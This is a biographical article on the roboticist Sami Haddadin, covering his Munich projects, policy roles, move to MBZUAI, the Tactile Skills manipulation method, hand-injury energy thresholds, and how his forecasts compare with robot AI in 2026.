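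The main projects had about 13 million euros available from 2021 to 2025, mostly for infrastructure, according to MIRMI's *KI.FABRIK BAYERN*. Haddadin led the infrastructure project. Klaus Bengler, an ergonomics professor, first led research and development, and Achim Lilienthal, a specialist in robot perception, later took over.

Collective learning was a central idea. For example, a robot might have a program for inserting a plug but need to find the right pressing force, speed and stiffness by trial and error. To use invented numbers, 200 trials of 15 seconds each would take one robot 50 minutes. Ten robots that share every result could divide up the trials and finish in about 5 minutes. For a similar plug, a robot could start from the settings already found and might need only 20 trials. As with the datasets recorded on Franka arms, sharing works best between identical robots.

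Haddadin's group had already demonstrated the idea with keys and locks. In a test that Faszination Forschung illustrated in 2019, a robot failed in all six cases on the first try and succeeded in five on the second. The test shows that the method can work, but six cases are too few to measure its reliability.

Haddadin predicted that a few thousand networked robots would pick up a small child's skills "within a blink of an eye", without years of computing on supercomputers. Robot learning has since moved largely towards big AI models instead, trained on large collections of recorded movements, some of them made with Franka arms. The idea that robots should pool their experience has held up better than the prediction that they would need little data and computing power.

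In 2023 the project opened a laboratory in the Deutsches Museum, Munich's science and technology museum, where visitors could watch the research. Vera Spaett, in *Technical University of Munich (TUM)*, describes around one hundred robot arms there that learn together, assemble cables and gearbox parts, and repeat tasks scientists have shown them. KI.FABRIK also lists a digital twin, a virtual copy that tracks the equipment in real time, and methods for controlling robots remotely. BMW and the drive maker Wittenstein supported demonstrations. These techniques work in a laboratory, and the factory itself is due by 2030.

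### The Leibniz Prize and academy memberships

Haddadin received the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, in Berlin on 13 March 2019. The German Research Foundation (DFG) had chosen ten winners from 122 nominees and awarded each 2.5 million euros. The DFG's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prizes 2019* praises his research on safe and intuitive physical contact between people and robots. The foundation singled him out for combining soft, reflex-like torque control with elastic mechanical design, using machine learning to plan collision-free paths, and transferring his results to industrial robots.

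The DFG credited the whole combination with making robots safe around people, although Haddadin's own work at DLR had found that softer joints gave no benefit in a hard blow to the head.

He joined acatech in 2019 and Leopoldina in 2021. The IEEE made him a fellow in 2024. According to Leopoldina, the German Patent and Trade Mark Office included his 2015 patent for a tactile robot in a 2021 list of the 41 most influential German patents since 1877.

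### Advising Brussels and Berlin

From 2018 to 2020 Haddadin was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 said that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy and accountability. The group then published policy and investment recommendations and, in 2020, a checklist that developers could use to assess their own systems. The guidelines were voluntary, but the European Union later drew on them for its AI Act.

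The group's members disagreed, so none of these texts can be taken as Haddadin's personal opinion. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained publicly that the group had removed the "red lines" for uses of AI that should never be allowed.

Over the same years Haddadin served as an expert on the German parliament's inquiry commission on AI. The commission's 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts studied how AI affects areas such as work, health, the economy and the state. They delivered their final report with recommendations to parliament in autumn 2020.

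Haddadin's statements in his own name at the time were mostly about public acceptance. In the 2019 magazine article, he argued that researchers had to find out what people want from robots and what they will not accept. He also said he was talking to legal experts about a possible framework for robotics and AI. "We needn't be afraid," he said, calling fear perhaps the most dangerous of all advisers. He expected machines to take over tedious and dangerous work and leave nurses more time for patients. He did not say in the article which rules he would support or oppose.

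### Ethicists in the development team

In 2020 Haddadin joined Stuart McLennan, Amelia Fiske and colleagues in publishing a more concrete proposal, *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He was the seventh of eight authors, and the last was Alena Buyx, a professor of medical ethics at TUM. General principles like those of the AI HLEG are too broad to guide an engineer's day-to-day decisions, so the paper proposed that ethicists work inside development teams from the start and help engineers deal with problems as they come up.

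For example, an ethicist in the team working on GARMI's pain detection could ask who may see the video of the patient and whether the software can read the face of someone partly paralysed by a stroke, early enough for the engineers to choose a different sensor. A committee that reviews the finished robot may only be able to approve it or turn it down.

Embedded ethicists need funding and enough technical knowledge to follow the work, and small companies may be unable to afford them. An ethicist who depends on the team for a salary and good working relations may also find it hard to object to the whole project, and by the time a team exists, someone has usually already decided to build the product. An adviser without the power to stop a product can still improve it, but outside regulators are also necessary.

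### The Bavarian AI Council

In December 2020, the Bavarian state government set up the Bavarian AI Council and made Haddadin its chairman, his most prominent policy role. The computational biologist Fabian Theis and Thomas Hahn of Siemens were co-chairs. The council's 21 members came from universities, other research institutes and business. According to the Bavarian State Government's *Staatsregierung etabliert hochkarätig besetzten KI-Rat* (2020), the council was to write strategic guidelines for a new state AI agency and advise ministers. The state's AI strategy also included 100 additional AI professorships.

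At the launch, Haddadin said the council would continue Bavaria's tradition in the field and set an international standard, "AI Made in Bavaria". His remarks emphasised regional competition more than regulation. His position also combined two interests, because the council advised on the state's technology programme, the Hightech Agenda, which also paid for KI.Fabrik. Some such overlap is hard to avoid when a government takes its advisers from the institutions it funds.

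The council helped start several projects, including a high-tech event at Munich's Automatica trade fair and a state health cloud that would give researchers access to medical data. It also set up working groups on generative AI and the EU's AI Act, according to MIRMI's *Bavarian AI Council Sami Haddadin remains chairman*.

In December 2023 Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, made the sharpest public comment on the Act at a council meeting, calling it a corset of regulation and saying Bavaria had to counter such hurdles with innovation-friendly policy. The Bavarian State Government's *Bayerns Digitalminister Mehring will einzigartige Expertise des Bayerischen KI-Rats stärker nutzen* (2023) attributes these views to Mehring alone, so they are not evidence of what Haddadin or the council thought of the law.

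### Leaving Munich

Haddadin left TUM in January 2025 for MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The two jobs seem to have overlapped, because MBZUAI had announced in October 2024 that he had joined. MIRMI's *TUM Robotics* (2025), which introduced the new leadership, gives no reason for his departure.

Lorenzo Masia, a specialist in wearable robots who had come from Heidelberg in October 2024, became executive director in April 2025, with Lilienthal as deputy. Masia praised the "visionary and strong rise of MIRMI" under Haddadin but instead prioritized consolidating the institute and turning more of its prototypes into viable businesses. Masia was still executive director in July 2026. König, whose team built the new GARMI, now works at Haddadin's former chair.

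The move also cut short his chairmanship of the Bavarian AI Council. The science minister, Markus Blume, had reappointed him for another five years. FAU's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Andreas Maier Appointed to the Bavarian AI Council* reports that Theis has since taken over, with Hahn and the computer scientist Björn Ommer as co-chairs. Leopoldina's profile still lists Haddadin as chairman.

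## Research and public statements at MBZUAI since 2024

MBZUAI is a research university for artificial intelligence in Masdar City, Abu Dhabi. It began with graduate programmes and had 140 faculty members by August 2026.

### The post and his present title

On 10 October 2024, MBZUAI (2024) announced that Haddadin had joined as vice president for research and professor of robotics. A week later, when launching its full robotics programme, MBZUAI (2024) said the post covered the university's entire research agenda, including work with industry and turning results into products. Yoshihiko Nakamura, a humanoid robotics specialist from the University of Tokyo, chaired the robotics department.

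The launch announcement also said that Haddadin still directed MIRMI in Munich. He held both posts for about three months, which probably explains why Leopoldina dates the Abu Dhabi job from 2025. In October 2025, he signed a research agreement with MIT as an MBZUAI vice president, according to MIT News' *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*.

His current title is less certain. In February 2026, MBZUAI's *Leadership and governance* page still listed him as vice president on the executive team. By July, the university's *Robotics Research Department* page listed him only as Professor of Robotics, although it listed two colleagues' additional posts as vice provost and department chair. On 19 August 2026, MBZUAI (2026) called him Chief Scientist for the Agentic Robotics Lab. The same release named Carlos Bustamante as associate dean for research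 and acting director of research translation, an area that had been part of Haddadin's remit. These changes suggest that Haddadin is no longer vice president, but the university did not say so in the release.

### How Tactile Skills turns a task into a program

His best-publicised research since the move is a method called Tactile Skills. *A process-centric manipulation taxonomy* (Johannsmeier, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June with Haddadin as last author, presents the method. Most of the work comes from Munich. The team submitted the paper in June 2023, and the funding included Haddadin's Leibniz Prize money and the KI.Fabrik programme.

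Johannsmeier and colleagues start from what skilled workers already know about a task. German vocational training covers more than 130 technical apprenticeships, with textbooks and standards that set out the steps, tolerances and permitted forces for common processes. By contrast, a neural network that maps camera images directly to motor commands needs a great deal of data, because it has to learn both what a task consists of and how to carry it out.

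A technician first describes the task in a fixed format. For an Ethernet plug, the description contains:

- **Objects:** the plug, the socket and an approach position in front of the socket.
- **Start condition:** the gripper holds the plug with enough force.
- **Steps:** the arm moves to the approach position, then towards the socket until it measures a set resistance, then pushes the plug in.
- **Success:** the plug is within a set distance of its final position.
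- **Failure:** the grip loosens, the contact force gets too high, the arm leaves its work area or time runs out.

The researchers next choose a policy, a program that determines how the hand should move and press at each moment. They use the taxonomy to narrow a library of policies in four rounds. For the plug, 11 policies produce the right kind of force over time. Five of those can reach the success condition, and three of the five go through the required steps in order. In the last round, the researchers pick the policy with the fewest adjustable settings because it is the easiest to tune. They still made these selections manually.

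The chosen policy presses the plug down with constant force while moving it in a looping pattern to overcome friction. A controller then converts the desired motion and force into joint torques:

τ = J(q)ᵀ [ f_d + K(x_d − x) + D(ẋ_d − ẋ) ]

This adds a desired force f_d and a desired velocity ẋ_d to the spring-like control from the Panda example. The robot can then press with a chosen force and still yield if the plug is slightly out of place.

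Learning leaves this structure fixed and adjusts only the stiffness K and damping D in the controller and the settings that shape the policy's motion and force. The robot may try only values within the technician's limits. In each learning run it makes 200 attempts, at first spread evenly over that range. Once it has enough successes, a classifier rejects settings likely to fail, and later attempts concentrate around those that worked. A small PC without a graphics processor can run all this.

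### Results on 28 tasks

The team tested 28 skills on a Franka Emika arm with a standard two-fingered gripper, running each 50 times. Where it made sense, they shifted the target from its taught position to imitate factory disturbances. They optimised separately for speed and for low contact torque, a measure of how gently the robot works. The table shows eight of the skills.

| Skill | Success, tuned for speed | Time | Success, tuned for gentle contact | Contact torque |
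|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert Ethernet plug | 100% | 1.04 s | 100% | 2.0 Nm |
| Insert key | 100% | 1.10 s | 98% | 3.0 Nm |
| Insert cylinder | 94% | 1.76 s | 92% | 3.2 Nm |
| Turn key | 95% | 0.71 s | 100% | 0.9 Nm |
| Cut cloth | 100% | 1.75 s | 100% | 6.1 Nm |
| Bend cables | 100% | 1.99 s | 100% | 4.4 Nm |
| Move lever | 100% | 1.33 s | 86% | 4.0 Nm |
| Swipe on a tablet | 100% | 1.40 s | 66% | 3.1 Nm |

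The success rate averaged 99.5% across all the skills when the team tuned for speed and 97.5% when it tuned for gentle contact. The results for the lever and the tablet were probably weak because a robot that presses too lightly can lose contact or fail to move the part.

In a longer test, the robot assembled a gripping mechanism used in bottling plants, with tolerances below 0.1 mm. It completed all eight steps in 100 seconds and succeeded in all 50 runs. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, which would be too high for many production lines.

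It is harder to judge how much the robots taught themselves. The whole study took about 6,000 attempts and a month of work. Two full learning runs for every skill, one for speed and one for gentleness, would have needed more than 10,000 attempts. The researchers explain that an expert programmer tuned some of the settings by hand, but in their main results they do not separate these from the settings the robots learned.

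They compared Tactile Skills with DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015. Tactile Skills needed "an order of magnitude less energy", or roughly a tenth as much, while the interview in MBZUAI's *Tools of the trade* (2025) gave the saving as up to 1,000 times. The comparison of success rates and speeds covered one task, inserting a cylinder.

The study did not test Tactile Skills against vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Johannsmeier and colleagues argue that tailored policies generally beat such models on narrowly specified tasks, but the experiments they cite date from 2019 and 2020, before those models appeared.

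The work has other practical limits. The gripper held every object by its shape, so the method did not have to cope with slipping. People taught the target positions by hand, and each new class of task still needed manual design. The researchers expect that technicians without robotics training could use the system, but they did not test this. MBZUAI reports pilot use in factories in Europe and China but does not name a company. In the paper, Haddadin declared a financial interest as a founder and minority shareholder of Franka Emika.

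### Injury limits for hands and fingers

Haddadin has also continued the injury research he began at DLR. In a factory, a robot is more likely to hit a worker's hand than their head, often with a tool or a sharp-edged part. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber et al., 2026) measures how much energy such a blow can carry before it breaks the skin. Haddadin is the last author, and the other six authors work in Munich.

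The team used pig feet in place of human hands. One pendulum carried the tissue and moved like a person's arm, and a second, representing the robot, struck it at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second. The researchers varied the robot's effective mass and used a wedge, a raw metal edge or a thin sheet as the tool. Earlier experiments had covered only straight-on blows, so this time the tool hit at an angle and slid along the skin.

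In 1,080 trials, 11% of impacts at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees caused a cut, abrasion or tendon injury. The skin stayed intact up to 2.68 joules with the wedge, 1.10 with the sheet and 0.78 with the edge. Energy is a convenient limit because a controller can calculate it from the robot's own motion:

E = ½ m v²

For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, like the DLR arm in the head tests, the edge's limit of 0.78 joules corresponds to 0.62 metres per second, and the wedge's limit corresponds to 1.16 metres per second. Straight-on blows injured the skin at less than half the energy of sliding ones, so the researchers recommend using the straight-on values for hands and fingers. Halving the energy limit for the edge would lower its speed limit to about 0.44 metres per second.

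Even these thresholds may be too high. The edge caused some cuts at the lowest energies the team tried, so its true threshold could be below 0.78 joules. The researchers also expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin. The thresholds are useful starting points for a controller, but they need a safety margin and apply only to contact areas similar in size to those tested.

The need for such data is growing as robots get multi-fingered hands. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found no safety standard that covers the pinching and crushing hazards specific to these hands. Existing standards for collaborative robots were written for robot arms.

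### Forecasts about embodied AI

Haddadin's public statements in this period are mostly about embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. In October 2024, two weeks into the new job, he spoke at a forum held by the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. "The next phase of AI is the ones with the bodies," he said (Al Khawaldeh, 2024, *MBZUAI researcher outlines AI's leap from digital to physical realm*). As an example, he described a doctor in Munich examining a patient in Abu Dhabi through a robot that can touch the patient safely. He also praised the level of investment in the United Arab Emirates.

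Haddadin gave the closing keynote at Columbia University's AI summit in New York on 4 March 2025. He argued that robots still lacked a true brain that could respond to a changing physical world, interact safely and learn from experience. He expected embodied AI to extend scientific research much as telescopes and microscopes had.

In a conversation after the talk, published in Columbia Engineering's *What Embodied AI Means for Discovery and Humanity*, he proposed that people ask the questions, set boundaries and contribute their knowledge of the field, while the AI finds answers faster and more accurately. Scientists could then spend less time in the laboratory. His proposal assumes that asking questions will remain a human strength, and he did not explain why an AI able to run the experiments could not also propose them.

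He also said, "I see a lot of dogmatism in AI research," but did not name a school of thought. He called for more mathematics and engineering alongside data science, and Tactile Skills is an example of this approach. In the MBZUAI interview that July, he argued that many physical skills can't be learned by observation alone, just as no one learns to play the guitar only by watching a guitarist.

Discussing jobs in the same interview, he described robots as "potential assistants, not replacements". He said they were nowhere near matching a skilled human in most practical situations and could preserve the skills of retiring tradespeople. Yet in MBZUAI's *New Physical AI-Framework Enables Rapid Learning of Complex Skills in Robotics* (2025), published less than two weeks earlier, he called the same research "an important leap toward widespread automation". A robot that learns a retiring worker's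 skill may fill a vacancy or remove the need to train a successor, depending largely on what employers choose. He did not address that choice.

### Robot control in late 2026

The forecast that AI would move into the physical world has held up well. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Germany and Hungary, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them with 96% success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted that Google did not disclose the number of attempts (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

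On other tasks, the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, where its predecessor had always failed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Tactile Skills scored higher on its own tasks, but the percentages are not directly comparable because those tasks were narrower and the robot had been taught the target positions.

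General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its own notes and code from practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 new scenes.

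Progress is also speeding up. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system could reliably finish 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks by November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier. "Reliably" means in at least four out of five attempts. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in them. Its index now ranks two language models above every system designed for robots. The general robot brain that Haddadin found missing in March 2025 is emerging from large models trained mostly on data from outside robotics, an approach he had given less weight.

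His emphasis on expert knowledge still has some support. In RoboColiseum, an October 2026 simulation test, four leading general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions but trailed the best of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. The Chinese AI outlet 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that one general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once the testers told it to hold the handles. A Tactile Skills specification contains this kind of practical knowledge. Johannsmeier and colleagues already planned to have language models write such specifications, which would combine the two approaches.

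### Safety and AI risk

Haddadin did not discuss people losing control of advanced AI in his remarks at the Aletihad Forum, at Columbia or in the MBZUAI interview. He came closest when he said that people would set the boundaries for AI research assistants, but he did not say how they would enforce those boundaries.

Haddadin has mostly used "safety" to mean safe physical contact. That remains necessary, but a robot that takes spoken instructions can also cause harm that a limit on force would not prevent, such as pouring bleach into a drinking glass. Google DeepMind released a test for this problem with Gemini Robotics 2.5, using hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reported that DeepMind's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model.

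Engineers combine learned control with fixed limits on speed and force and with zones the robot may not enter. Haddadin's injury research helps them set the limits on physical contact, but screening instructions requires separate safeguards.
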